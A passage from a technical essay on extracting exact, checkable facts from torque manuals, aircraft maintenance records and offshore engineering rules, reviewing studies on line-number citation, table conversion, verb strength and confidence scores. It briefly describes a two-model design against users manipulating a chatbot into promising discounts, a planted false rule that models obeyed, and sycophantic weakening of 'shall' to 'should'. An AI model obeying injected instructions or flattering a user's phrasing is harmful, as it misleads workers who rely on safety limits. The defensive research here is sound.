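7: Torque the bolts to 25 Nm.
8: Do not exceed 28 Nm.

A mechanic asks how tight the steel bolts should be.

| Model returns | Program prints | Result |
|---|---|---|
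| 3–5 | STEEL BOLTS. Torque the bolts to 40 Nm. Do not exceed 45 Nm. | Complete |
| 4 | Torque the bolts to 40 Nm. | The limit is missing |
| 7, 8 | Torque the bolts to 25 Nm. Do not exceed 28 Nm. | The wrong bolts, with no heading to show it |
| 4, 8 | Torque the bolts to 40 Nm. Do not exceed 28 Nm. | Two real sentences that contradict each other |

In the second row, the printed sentence is exact, its anchor is correct, and it supports the target torque, but the row doesn't show the mechanic that the next line sets a limit.

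The third row is more dangerous than the last because nothing about it looks odd, whereas the contradiction in the last row would make a mechanic stop. *Clean & Clear* dealt with lost headings by putting the section name in front of every line. Line 7 would then read "ALUMINIUM BOLTS: Torque the bolts to 25 Nm." This is easy to do and should be standard, but it doesn't help with exceptions stated elsewhere, such as a note on another page that the bolts are single-use.

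The example prompt about hypertensive emergencies gives the wrong line number as its answer. The answer is "1", but line 1 defines urgency. Perhaps someone counted from one instead of zero. A doctor would probably notice the mistake because the line contains the word "urgency", but a line that began "This refers to" would give no such clue.

Copied text can still mislead. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, had people check 1,600 news summaries that 16 systems had made entirely from extracted text. They found at least one problem in 30% of them. The most common, in 15% of summaries, was a word such as "he" or "that" whose referent had been left out. In one summary of an article about Mount Everest, "More than 200 climbers have died" came just before "to clean up the trash", although the climbers had died trying to reach the top. These were older systems, and guidelines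 rely less on pronouns than news does, but a line that begins "Otherwise" or "If so" depends just as much on the line before it.

Line selection also can't follow a reference to something outside the text. A doctor asked when a patient with a kidney stone could go home. The answer listed the criteria but left out the size and position of the stone, which were in a separate table. The clinicians called this a minor omission because the doctor could look up the missing details.

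The topic step can select the wrong guideline, because its prompt requires the model to choose the closest one even if none fits. If a collection covers chronic lung disease but not asthma, a question about oxygen for an asthma patient could get accurately quoted lines about the wrong illness. The line-selection prompt also has no instruction for cases where no line is relevant. Printing the guideline's title with every answer would help readers catch these mistakes, and a "none of these" option could prevent some of them.

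The guarantee of exact wording applies only to the text file that the program numbered. The team produced that file by converting the guidelines from PDF and cleaning them by hand. If that step loses a symbol, line selection will print the damaged line as is. *Clean & Clear* contains such an error in its table of test cases, where a kidney-function result that should be ">90" appears as "¿90".

### Exact quotations beside the model's own words

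Doctors may accept unedited guideline lines as an answer, but most users prefer a sentence that addresses their question. Several systems therefore use one step to select the passages and another to write the answer.

Cherubin and Paverd (2025), in *Highlight & Summarize*, used this approach to stop users from tricking a company's chatbot into, for example, promising a discount. A "highlighter" model sees the question and picks passages, and code checks that each is an unbroken, exact match with the document. A "summarizer" model then writes the answer from those passages without seeing the question, so the user can't give it instructions.

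A model acting as judge rated 95% of the answers correct on a set of invented documents, compared with 94% for ordinary RAG. On biomedical questions, the figures were 89% and 86%. For those questions, the judge preferred the worded answer to the bare quotations in 67% of cases and preferred the quotations in 2%.

Hiding the question from the summarizer creates a new risk for safety limits. Suppose a mechanic asks for the maximum torque and the highlighter picks only "Torque the bolts to 40 Nm." Without the question, the summarizer may write "Tighten the bolts to 40 Nm", which is true but which the mechanic could mistake for the maximum. The version with the best correctness scores declined only about 1% of the questions that the documents couldn't answer, while ordinary RAG declined 24%. Cherubin and Paverd acknowledge that the summarizer can also hallucinate.

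Model providers now offer exact quotation as a standard feature. The programmer Simon Willison traces the idea to Matt Yeung, who called it Deterministic Quoting. Anthropic's *Citations* describes how it works with Claude. Software splits a document into sentences, Claude writes its answer with pointers to sentences, and the software fills in the quoted text from the document. An earlier version of the page said that the citations are therefore "guaranteed to contain valid pointers".

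A valid pointer doesn't guarantee that the cited sentence supports the claim. For example, Claude could write "Target torque: 45 Nm" and point to "Do not exceed 45 Nm." But the feature makes that error easy to see, because it shows the cited sentence, which Claude can't alter, beside the claim.

Anthropic recommends that anyone extracting values into a database ask for one line per field, then check separately for omissions, because the software doesn't guarantee that every field has a value and at least one citation. Prompting for only structured data may produce few citations or none. Scanned pages can't be cited. Citations give only page numbers for PDFs, but character positions for plain text.

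A designer can also choose the units of text that Claude cites. Automatic splitting would make the torque target and the torque limit separate units, so Claude could cite the target without the limit. If the designer instead defines one block containing both sentences, any citation of the target includes the limit. Somebody has to decide which sentences belong together, which is a lot of work for a long manual but has to be done only once per edition.

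Google's equivalent is looser. According to Google's *File search*, a response "may include citations", which contain the chunk of text that the search retrieved and, where available, a page number. The documentation's example limits chunks to 200 tokens. An auditor would have to find the relevant sentence in the chunk, but the surrounding text might also reveal a limit that the answer left out. Unlike Anthropic's feature, Google's can cite images.

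In all these designs, the code handles the wording, but the model still has to choose the passage, which is harder. Recski and colleagues tested this choice on 100 pairs of a question and a passage, 53 of which contained nothing relevant. With the broader prompt, Mistral Small returned nothing for only 35. A small model trained for the task did best, with a word-level F1 of 53.6 out of 100; the best general-purpose language model scored 48.7. The questions were vague search phrases, and the annotators had trouble agreeing on the right passages, so scores should be higher for a question like "What is the maximum torque?"

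### Searching one document until little is left

The methods so far ask once. Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, ask repeatedly. Their method, EVE, has three stages:

1. Extraction. Up to four prompts approach the document from different angles, each asking for the complete list of facts. A program pools the results.
2. Validation. Up to four further prompts ask whether each candidate is really in the document and whether it duplicates another. A candidate needs at least half the votes to stay.
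3. Enumeration. A program goes through every combination of the surviving items and has the model write about each one, so that the model doesn't decide when the list is finished.

They tested it on 100 patents for technical systems. The models had to do the first step of a hazard analysis, which is to list components such as sensors and actuators (parts like motors and valves that act on the outside world).

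If each search finds a given fact with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of m searches finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

A single search found 66% of the components. The formula then predicts the second column below, and the others contain the measured averages for four models:

| Searches | Predicted recall | Measured recall | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|
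| 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.17 |

The second search helped as much as the formula predicts, but later searches barely helped, and four searches missed 8% of the components instead of the predicted 1%. The searches aren't independent, because a component that is hard to recognise from one angle tends to be hard to recognise from the others. Beyond the second search, Chen and Fleming's data contradict their claim that omissions fall exponentially with the number of searches.

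Precision fell sharply because the pool contained many wrong items and duplicates. For a document with 100 components, the four searches would return roughly 540 entries and find 92 of the components. Four rounds of validation raised precision to 0.74 but lowered recall to 0.81, leaving about 81 correct entries and 29 false ones. Chen and Fleming report this as a 24% improvement in recall, which is true relative to a single search, but validation lost 11 of the 92 components that the four searches had found. They write that the models rarely misjudged whether an item was valid, and attribute most of the remaining errors to aliases, such as "front radar" and "obstacle detection sensor" for the same part. Some of the lost components may therefore be distinct parts that the models merged by mistake.

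Enumeration raised the average number of hazard cases per patent from 4 to 111, which shows how early a model stops when it writes a list freely. Nobody checked how many of the 111 were sensible, and no combination can include a component that was left out of the first stage.

The models in this test, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are old, and newer ones would probably find more on the first search. Chen and Fleming themselves consider the results too weak for safety-critical use.

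Line selection would suit repeated searches better than free-text lists do. If two searches both return line 5, they have found the same thing, so the program can pool the results without asking a model about aliases. *Clean & Clear* effectively did this when it merged five runs, which together found every reference line at a precision of 0.43. The prompts would have to differ, though, because repeating one prompt at a temperature of zero adds little.

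Line numbers can also help find facts the model missed. After the model has processed a whole manual, a program can list every line that no entry cites. If the database has the target torque but no maximum, "Do not exceed 45 Nm" appears on that list, and a reviewer can read the list instead of the full manual. The check works only if the model cites only the lines each entry needs. A model told to include every line that might be relevant could cite the limit as background for the target torque, and the limit would no longer appear on the list.

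## Aircraft maintenance: manuals with tables and drawings, records in shorthand

Line numbers and exact quotations work only if a document exists as clean text, but much of an aircraft maintenance manual is tables and drawings. Many PDF files store a table as characters at positions on the page, without recording which heading a number belongs under, so a conversion program has to work that out before a language model reads the table. Reports of aircraft failures are plain text, but they are so short and abbreviated that experts disagree about which facts they contain.

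### How a torque limit can change columns

Suppose the torque manual has this table on page 113, under the note "All values in Nm":

| Bolts | Torque, dry | Torque, lubricated | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 40 | 32 | 45 |
| Aluminium | 25 | | 28 |

The manual gives no torque for lubricated aluminium bolts, so that cell is empty. A conversion program may skip the gap and also lose the note:

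| Bolts | Torque, dry | Torque, lubricated | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 40 | 32 | 45 |
| Aluminium | 25 | 28 | |

A model that reads this transcript perfectly will report a torque of 28 for lubricated aluminium bolts, and no maximum. But 28 Nm is the maximum the manual allows, and a lubricated bolt ends up tighter than a dry one at the same torque. The missing unit is also dangerous, because a mechanic who reads the 40 for steel bolts as foot-pounds will apply about 54 Nm, above the limit of 45 Nm.

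The entry's character anchor leads to the "28" in the transcript, the quotation matches exactly, and the PDF's hash is correct. None of these checks compares the transcript with the printed page. Transcription can lose even more from drawings, because their labels may come out as a list of words without the arrows that connect them to the parts.

*Extraction of tabulated statistical results with tableParser* (2026) describes such losses. When tableParser's developers saved a Word document as a PDF and ran the program on it, one table came out garbled. The conversion package they used also treats a table that continues on the next page as two tables, and it can't extract captions or footnotes from PDFs. The second half of a torque table could therefore lose its column headings, and a lost footnote might have contained the unit.

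Newer converters still make mistakes. *From Diagnosis to Correction* (2026) compared the output of several strong converters, including MinerU2.5-Pro and PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, with the original tables. It sorted the recurring errors into nine types and collected 916 images of real tables for testing. The images were chosen by hand to expose failures, so error rates on them would be higher than on an ordinary manual.

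*Beyond String Matching* (2026) tests 21 converters on generated pages, each holding about 4.5 tables taken from the source files of recent scientific papers. The source files contain the true content of every cell, so nobody has to type an answer key. An aircraft manufacturer with the source files of its own manuals could measure the error rate on its torque tables in the same way. Even a low rate would matter, because with one random error in every 200 cells, nearly a fifth of 40-cell tables would contain a mistake.

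### An anchor on the page image

A safer anchor marks a region of the page image by storing a page number and two opposite corners of a box, for example "page 113, from (388, 412) to (402, 424)". PDF coordinates are usually in points, 72 to the inch, measured from the lower left corner of the page. Software can cut the box out of the original page and show it beside the extracted entry.

To spot the error, the reviewer needs to see the row label, the column heading and the note about units. A box around "28" alone is not enough, because the entry also has "28". The simplest solution is to show the whole table with the number outlined, so the reviewer can easily see that 28 is in the "Maximum" column.

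The coordinates should come from the file, not from the language model. A digital PDF records the position of each character, and text-recognition software for scans can return a box for every word. If the model writes the coordinates, they may be wrong even when the value is right, as the tests in *ExtractBench Pro* showed.

With boxes, the search for uncited lines can also cover tables. A program could shade every number that an entry cites and leave the rest for a reviewer. This check would miss the misplaced 28, which would be shaded because an entry cites it.

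### Searching the Cessna 172 manual as pictures

Ha, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Technician Search Burden*, built a search system for the 961-page maintenance manual of the Cessna 172, a common light aircraft, without converting any of it to text. Earlier studies they cite found that technicians spend 20% to 40% of their time looking for information. Work on one connector of an Airbus A320 required 62 manual sections and 11 other documents.

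The system treats every page as an image and divides it into small patches. A vision model converts each patch into a vector, and does the same for each token of a technician's question. For every question token, the program finds the most similar patch on the page, then adds up these best matches:

score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · pⱼ)

Here qᵢ is the vector of question token i, and pⱼ is the vector of patch j. A question about the torque for half-inch steel tubing can match "torque" in a table's title, "steel" in a column heading and "1/2" in a row label. The system sends the five highest-scoring pages as images to GPT-4.1, which writes an answer.

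To test it, Ha and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the manual and write 400 questions with answers and page numbers. Two maintenance researchers and two certified technicians reviewed them. These are the shares of the right pages that the search found:

| Type of question | In first place | Among the first five |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 77.5% | 100% |
| Cautions and safety notes | 77.5% | 94.5% |
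| Procedures | 73.5% | 95.0% |
| Drawings and tables | 47.3% | 84.0% |
| All | 69.0% | 93.4% |

The perfect result for specifications comes from 100 questions, so by the rule of three the true miss rate could still be about 3%. The questions may also be easier than a mechanic's, because Claude wrote them with the manual at hand and they probably share its vocabulary. A mechanic might ask about a "spacer" that the manual lists as a "washer".

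On an ordinary processor, the search took 11.9 seconds on average and generating the answer took another 5.0 seconds, at a cost of about one cent. Ha and colleagues did not time technicians doing the same searches by hand, so the time saved is unknown.

The accuracy of the answers is unknown too. For 100 questions, the study reports an average similarity of 87.2% to the reference answers. The measure, BERTScore, matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other, so a wrong digit in a long answer may barely lower the score. In one example, the system correctly gave the torque for half-inch steel tubing as 450 to 500 inch-pounds and scored 0.866. An answer about a door seal scored higher, at 0.899, although it referred the technician only to "Figure 201, View B-B" on "the first image". The manual has a Figure 201 in every chapter, and "the first image" means the first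 of the five pages the search found. Software should replace that phrase with the manual's own section and page number.

The system can also produce a heatmap of the patches that matched each word of the question. The heatmap helps explain why the search chose a page, but it can't replace an anchor. For a question about torque, it may highlight "steel" and "torque" but not the torque value that answers the question, because that value wasn't in the question.

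### When the search misses the page

One test question was how to remove a radio antenna. The manual's procedure, on page 337, has three steps: switch off the master switch, remove four screws and washers, and pull the antenna away to disconnect its cable. The search returned five wrong pages, including page 338, which has only a drawing of the antenna.

GPT-4.1 wrote a five-step procedure from the drawings. It began with the cable, which comes last in the manual, and did not mention the master switch. An anchor to page 338 would confirm that the screws and antenna exist, but the drawing there doesn't show the order of the steps or whether the power should be off.

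Another question concerned a caution about installing an avionics unit, the GIA 63. The procedure begins on page 333, and the caution is on page 336, after two figures. The search found page 333 but missed the caution because it scores each page separately. Three of the five pages it returned only mention the GIA 63 in connection with other equipment. A reviewer who checked the answer against only those five pages could not tell that a caution was missing.

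The search also failed to find a drawing of the GRS 77, a navigation unit. The drawing is titled "Forward Avionics Equipment Installation" and doesn't include the unit's name or the word "magnetometer", both of which were in the question. The text elsewhere only refers to Figure 201.

Ha and colleagues suggest better handling of surrounding pages. Adding just the page before and after each result would have brought in the antenna procedure but not the GIA 63 caution, which is three pages from the start of its section. Fetching the whole section would be better. Aviation manuals already number their sections by system, subsystem and unit, so a program could store that number with every page. Combining it with the figure number would also distinguish one Figure 201 from another.

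### Seventeen words in capital letters

Failure reports need no table conversion, but their shorthand makes them hard to read. *Trusted Knowledge Extraction for Operations and Maintenance Intelligence* (Mealey, Karr and colleagues, 2025) introduces OMIn, a dataset drawn from the accident and incident files of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Its 2,748 maintenance-related records date from 1975 to 2022, average 17 words and are mostly in capital letters. One describes an aircraft with "high oil temp" that landed "off airpor", the last word cut short. The records describe events that pilots and ground crews noticed, so they are not mechanics' own logs.

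Mealey and colleagues tested sixteen language-processing tools, four for each of four tasks. They wanted tools that an organisation could run privately, so they excluded models with more than 13 billion parameters. They also excluded general chat models. None of the tools had been trained on aviation text.

| Task | Example | Best result among the four tools |
|---|---|---|
| Find the things mentioned | "high oil temp", "cargo door" | F1 of 0.27 |
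| Recognise repeated mentions of one thing | Two references to the same aircraft | F1 of 0.8, on 18 cases |
| Link each thing to an entry in Wikidata, a public database | Aviation fuel, not the band called Fuel | F1 of 0.20 |
| Extract relations | The brake is part of the aircraft | No answer key; an expert judged the output |

NLTK, which scored best on the first task, labelled everything it found as an organisation. Among the relation tools, REBEL extracted 4,766 relations from the full dataset, but only 30% of a sample of 181 were true. For one version of PL-Marker, 99% of the 126 relations that the expert checked were correct, but it found relations in only 10% of the records.

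Mealey and colleagues rated all sixteen tools at level 1 or 2 on a nine-level technology readiness scale. Levels 1 and 2 cover basic research, and level 9 means a technology has been proven in operation.

### How many facts are in a hundred records?

The low scores are partly due to the answer key, whose size depends on the labelling rules. Mealey and colleagues labelled the things mentioned in 100 records under several sets of rules. Rules from CoNLL-2003, a standard news dataset, gave 44 items. Two other general sets of rules, OntoNotes and ACE-2005, gave 61 and 195. The team's own rules, which added aircraft parts, failures and phases of flight, gave 509.

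A tool's score therefore depends heavily on the rules. One version of Stanza, for example, had an F1 of 0.66 against the OntoNotes key and 0.16 against the aviation key. It recognises people, places, organisations and quantities quite well, but an accident analyst also needs the names of the broken parts.

Mealey and colleagues made no answer key for relations because the tools classify them differently. One tool uses a list of 220 relations and another a list of six, so a common key would favour whichever tool had the most similar list. They thought the only rigorous solution was to retrain all the tools on one set of aviation relations, which they left for later work with maintenance experts.

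One FAA record shows why even experts may disagree. It describes an engine that quit after takeoff and includes the note "Wing fuel tank sumps were not drained during preflight because they were frozen." Sumps are low points where water collects, and pilots drain them to keep the water out of the engine.

| Possible fact | Basis |
|---|---|
| The sumps belong to the wing fuel tank | The wording |
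| Ice prevented the draining | The word "because" |
| The missed draining made the engine quit | An inference from how fuel systems work |

An investigator looking for causes would want the last fact most, but someone extracting only what the record states would leave it out. If a model includes it, an auditor can call it a hallucination or a correct finding, because nobody has written down rules for deciding which it is.

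### KEO: a graph built from the records

*KEO* (Ai, Karr and colleagues, 2025) later added an answer key for relations in the same 100 records, with 14 types of relation. The strict rule required both ends of a relation to be among the items already labelled, which gave 84 relations. The loose rule let annotators add new items, which gave 325, and the number of causal relations rose from 13 to 93. If the longer list includes all of the shorter one, a model that matched the loose key perfectly would have a precision of 26% under the strict rule, and a model that matched the strict key perfectly would have a recall of 26% under the loose rule.

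The KEO system uses GPT-4o to extract relations such as "has cause" from records. These relations become the links of a graph, and a program counts how often each one occurs. Ai and colleagues give the example of frozen fuel sumps, linked to "engine quit" with a weight of 21. To answer a question, the system finds the items in the graph closest to it in meaning, follows their links and passes the strongest connections as text to a smaller model.

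Another model then graded the answers from 1 to 5. On 83 questions about patterns in the whole dataset, such as seasonal trends, Google's Gemma 3 scored 4.34 with a graph of 100 records, 4.08 with ordinary RAG and 3.65 without retrieval. On 50 questions about what repair to make, ordinary RAG scored slightly higher than the graph, 3.87 to 3.80.

These grades are little evidence of whether the links are correct. GPT-4o built the graph, wrote the pattern questions and graded the answers. Ai and colleagues also tested a graph built from the human annotations and one built by Phi-4-mini, a much weaker model. Both scored 4.31 on the pattern questions. Either all three graphs were about equally good, or the grading didn't detect the differences between them.

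The graph also makes tracing harder. A link with a weight of 21 combines 21 statements, and the published prompt calls for relations but not supporting quotations. An auditor would need the record number and source wording for each statement. Ai and colleagues describe KEO as a decision-support tool whose output people must validate in any safety-critical use.

### SmolLM2 and a key that nearly doubled

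*Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested SmolLM2, a small open-weight model with 1.7 billion parameters, on 300 accident narratives from the US National Transportation Safety Board. These texts were longer, averaging 164 words. The model had to extract concepts in eight categories, such as hazards and consequences, with supporting quotations, and identify which concepts contributed to or resulted in others.

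| Worked examples in the prompt | Concepts, F1 | Relations, F1 | Quotations found word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0 | No usable quotations |
| One | 0.31 | 0.07 | 52% |
| Four, always the same | 0.32 | 0.05 | 54% |
| Four, chosen for similarity | 0.32 | 0.04 | 59% |

The model malformed 41% of its relations, including 349 in which it wrote "RESULT_IN" instead of "RESULTS_IN". Software that allows only valid labels could prevent much of this, but it wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that only 82 of the 1,068 well-formed relations were right.

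The answer key grew during the study from 2,990 concepts and 248 relations to 3,763 concepts and 467 relations, after three aviation reviewers reconciled their annotations. A system that extracted exactly the first set of relations would have a recall of at most 53% against the second. The reviewers' original annotations could be compared for 232 narratives, and all three agreed on whether a narrative contained any relations in only 65% of these.

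Nanyonga and colleagues also discuss a study by Xiang, Chen and Yang, which reported relation accuracies of 98.3% to 100% on reports from the same agency. Both results can be correct because the studies used different models and methods. Xiang, Chen and Yang gave their models more of each report, including the official probable cause, and checked only the relations that the models produced, so missing relations didn't lower the score.

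### What larger models change

Qwen3-8B, a larger model than SmolLM2, performed much better on these texts. On 35 of the narratives, with one worked example, its F1 was 0.51 for concepts and 0.35 for relations, compared with SmolLM2's 0.36 and 0.05. Nanyonga and colleagues used the first 35 narratives in processing order, so the exact gap may not hold for the other 265. They still recommend treating the output as candidates for human review and checking each concept, quotation and relation separately.

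*CAMB* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models, including Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1, on multiple-choice questions about aircraft maintenance and found accuracy between 60% and 70%. The test measured knowledge, not extraction, and its models are more than a year old. Today's strongest models should make far fewer formatting errors and recognise far more abbreviations than the tools Mealey and colleagues tested, so the 2025 readiness ratings are a poor guide to them.

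A stronger model can't determine whether the auditor wants 84 relations or 325. As models improve, disagreements over the answer key will account for a larger share of their apparent errors. Before running the extraction, a company should therefore write the rules, including which relations count and whether the model may infer causes. Two people should then label a sample independently, and the company should report the version of the key with every score.

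This takes little effort for a torque table, because two engineers who read the same cell will nearly always write down the same number. For failure records, the company first has to settle cases like the frozen sumps.

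## Offshore engineering rules: when "shall" becomes "should"

Drafters of engineering standards give certain verbs fixed meanings, which reduces the room for argument, but a language model can still get the verb wrong. *Shall be machined*, a 2026 study by Garigliotti, Johansen and colleagues from the University of Bergen and the Norwegian energy company Equinor, gives an example from Equinor's internal rulebook: "All surfaces in contact with hydraulic oil shall be machined." (Machining turns a rough casting or forging into a precisely finished part.) Asked what "should be done" with such surfaces, GPT-4.1-nano answered that they "should be machined".

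The rulebook uses "shall" for requirements and "should" only for recommendations, a difference that would not matter in conversation. A worker who reads that answer may therefore conclude that a rough forged piston is acceptable. An anchor would lead to the right sentence, and nearly every word of the answer would match it.

### Why one verb matters

The drafting rules of ISO/IEC (2021), two of the main international standards bodies, define the verbs like this:

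| Verb | Meaning in a standard |
|---|---|
| shall | Requirement: anyone who deviates from it cannot claim to conform |
| should | Recommendation: a particularly suitable choice that doesn't exclude others |
| may | Permission |
| can | Possibility or capability |
| must | A constraint from outside the document, such as a law of nature |

Commands also express requirements, and "do not" is an accepted equivalent of "shall not". If the torque manual followed these rules, "Do not exceed 45 Nm" would be a requirement, and a model that rewrote it as "The torque should not exceed 45 Nm" would weaken it. The drafting rules also disallow "may not" for prohibitions. In ordinary English, "may not" can mean either that something is forbidden or that it might not happen.

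A standard is binding only if a law or contract makes it so. The Federal Register's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026) explains that industry standards have the force of law once the US Department of the Interior incorporates them into its offshore regulations, but that this applies only to the edition cited.

A regulation can change what "should" means. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 workers, the US offshore regulator issued an emergency rule containing the sentence "If any incorporated document uses the word should, it means must". Companies objected that the American Petroleum Institute's incorporated documents alone used the word 14,000 times, according to *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations on the Outer Continental Shelf* (2012), published by BSEE, the agency that took over offshore safety. An institute official, quoted in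 Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Government*, put the number of cases at about 80,000. He warned that making one recommendation about cleaning and testing equipment compulsory would require extra heavy lifts, which are among the most dangerous jobs offshore.

BSEE dropped the sentence in 2012 but kept its older position that an incorporated recommendation generally becomes a minimum standard, unless the regulation that incorporates it provides otherwise. One regulation that does so requires operators only to describe how they evaluated a document's best practices. Where the general rule applies, a model's entry could copy "should" correctly from a standard and still understate the legal duty, so the entry also needs an anchor to the regulation.

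### Sixty questions, each with a tempting wrong answer

Garigliotti and colleagues built 60 test cases from Equinor's rulebook, 29 with open questions and 31 with yes-or-no questions. Their abstract credits domain experts with the annotation, but the methods section describes the annotators as two data scientists on the company's research staff. Each case has a question, a passage, a strictly correct answer and a near miss that a casual reader might accept. The cases cover four kinds of error:

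| Error | Correct answer | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened obligation | The surfaces shall be machined | The surfaces should be machined |
| Strengthened recommendation | Document architecture decisions, preferably with the C4 method | You must use C4 |
| Incomplete list | All eight duties of a task leader | Seven duties, without "ensuring reporting" |
| Missing condition | A vendor's crew may start work after safety training and a documented analysis of the site's hazards | The crew may start after safety training |

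The models were GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-5-nano and, in some experiments, GPT-4o, all from the selection available on Equinor's computing platform. The prompts were built from interchangeable parts:

- the passage
- definitions of "shall", "should", "may" and "can"
- a reminder to use those definitions
- an instruction to give priority to the passage if its verb and the question's verb conflict
- an instruction to prefer the stricter verb, with or without the hint that "shall" is stricter than "should"
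- a request for an explanation

Every prompt in the main experiments also asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100.

### Three influences on an answer

A model stores knowledge in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A prompt can supply other knowledge, such as a passage from a rulebook. Without the passage, GPT-4.1-nano recommended keeping the hydraulic surfaces clean and inspecting them for wear, which is sensible advice but not the rule. When given the passage, it recommended machining. Extraction depends on supplied knowledge overriding stored knowledge.

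Garigliotti and colleagues planted a false passage saying that an engineer who has repaired a leak must destroy the repaired device and all the tools used. All three models included this rule in their output. A document's source and edition therefore have to be checked before the model processes it.

The study's charts show how many answers reached each level of stated confidence. Adding the passage usually raised confidence, especially for GPT-5-nano on open questions, which it sometimes answered with "I don't know" when it didn't have the passage. This is consistent with the models switching from stored knowledge to what the prompt asserted, but the study doesn't count how often they did.

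The third influence is the wording of the question. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to favour what the user seems to want or believe over an accurate answer. *Ask Don't Tell*, a summary of research at the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that a user's phrasing affects how sycophantic a model is. Garigliotti and colleagues interpret the change from "shall" to "should" as sycophancy because the question used the weaker verb. A simpler explanation is that models learn from text written by people, who usually answer a "should" question with "should". The published results don't include a comparison that changes only the question's verb, which would show how much the verb matters.

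Instructions helped less than one would hope. In one case, the passage was "The engineer is obliged to sign the leak recovery protocol on application." GPT-5-nano had to answer the question "What should engineers do after finishing repairing the leak?" under eight versions of the prompt:

| Added to the passage | Verb in the answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | should |
| Definitions | should |
| Definitions and a reminder to use them | should |
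| Definitions and priority for the passage | should |
| Definitions and priority for the stricter verb | should |
| Definitions and the hint that "shall" is stricter | should, "as they are obliged to do so" |
| Definitions, priority for the stricter verb and the hint | must |
| All of these except the reminder | must |

The definitions may not have helped much because they don't cover "is obliged to". The same model kept "shall" in the hydraulic-oil case without any definitions, so the error is also hard to predict.

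Telling a model to prefer the stricter verb can cause the opposite error. Another question was "Do I need to document my testing practices for my software?" The passage only recommends this, using "should", but "need" in the question is stricter, so a model that followed the instruction literally would call the documentation compulsory. Across nine prompts, GPT-5-nano began its answer with "Yes" six times. With the definitions alone, it changed the passage's "should" to "must". A false obligation is usually safer than a false recommendation, but it can also be dangerous, as the extra lifts offshore show.

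Garigliotti and colleagues call the weakened verb a frequent problem but give no error rate. Two of the three models they tested are the smallest in their families, and all three are well behind today's best, so the study can't show how often a current leading model would make this mistake.

### An explanation that contradicts the answer

Asking for an explanation made almost no difference to GPT-4.1-nano's confidence but clearly raised GPT-4o's, especially on open questions. Neither result shows whether the answers became more accurate.

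In the hydraulic-oil case, GPT-4o answered that the surfaces "should be machined", but its explanation quoted the rule with "shall" and described it as a "clear directive". A reviewer could catch the error by comparing the answer with the explanation, but a system that used only the confidence score could not. Asking for explanations also tended to raise that score.

### Can confidence scores find the doubtful facts?

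A company might accept facts with high confidence scores and have a person check the rest. This works only if wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones. The EU's draft Annex 22 requires a logged confidence score for the models it permits.

To test this, Garigliotti and colleagues showed the models the correct answer and the near miss separately and asked how confident they were in each. These are the average differences, in points out of 100:

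| Prompt | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| No passage | 1.125 | 1.65 |
| No passage, with definitions and reminder | 4.375 | 6.1 |
| With passage | 0 | 1.175 |
| With passage, definitions and reminder | 2.5 | −0.925 |

The differences of 3.25 to 4.45 in the abstract are how much adding the definitions widened the gap between right and wrong answers when there was no passage. They could easily be mistaken for the gap itself. With the passage, as in normal extraction, the gap was never more than 2.5 points. In one setting, GPT-5-nano was slightly more confident in the near misses than in the right answers.

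The wording of the prompt may have narrowed the gap. It included the instruction "Assume that the possible answer is a correct answer to the question" before the request for a score. A model that followed this instruction would be unlikely to give the near miss a low score.

A gap of 2.5 points would be of little use for finding errors. Suppose, for illustration, that one fact in ten is wrong, and that the scores of right and wrong facts each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. A randomly chosen right fact would score higher than a randomly chosen wrong one only 57% of the time. Checking the lowest-scoring fifth of the facts would find about 27% of the errors, compared with 20% for a randomly chosen fifth.

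Garigliotti and colleagues are more optimistic and conclude that a single score can be trusted. They repeated each prompt ten times, and with the passage, the scores varied little and mostly stayed between 80 and 100. But consistent scores can still be wrong, just as consistent answers can.

They also report that confidence correlated more strongly with correctness as they added instructions to the prompt. However, one of their measures of correctness was BLEU, which compares the words in an answer with those in a reference. They gave single words a weight of 0.1 and pairs of neighbouring words a weight of 0.9, so for answers as long as the reference,

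BLEU = (share of matching words)^0.1 × (share of matching pairs)^0.9

If the reference is "The forged piston surfaces shall be machined", replacing "shall" with "should" leaves six of seven words and four of six word pairs intact, for a score of 0.68. The correct answer "Machining is mandatory for forged piston surfaces" matches only three words and two pairs and scores 0.34, half the score of the dangerous answer. The other measure checks for key phrases such as "shall" and "is recommended", which suits these cases better but misses other errors.

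### Asking the same question several times

Part of the problem is that a stated confidence score is generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models learn how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they do. One alternative is to ask the question again and count how many of the new answers match the first:

agreement = matching answers ÷ additional answers

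If the first answer is "shall be machined" and three more runs give "shall", "should" and "shall", the agreement score is 2/3. A company could have a person check every fact that scores below 1.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared this measure with stated confidence on 99 trivia questions. The figures below are the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5.

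| Measure | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Confidence requested afterwards | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |
| Average of agreement and confidence stated with the answer | 0.973 | 0.926 |

Agreement was the least effective measure for both models because they often repeated their mistakes. For four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight, all three extra answers agreed with the original wrong answer. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few errors. Averaging the two measures gave no statistically reliable improvement.

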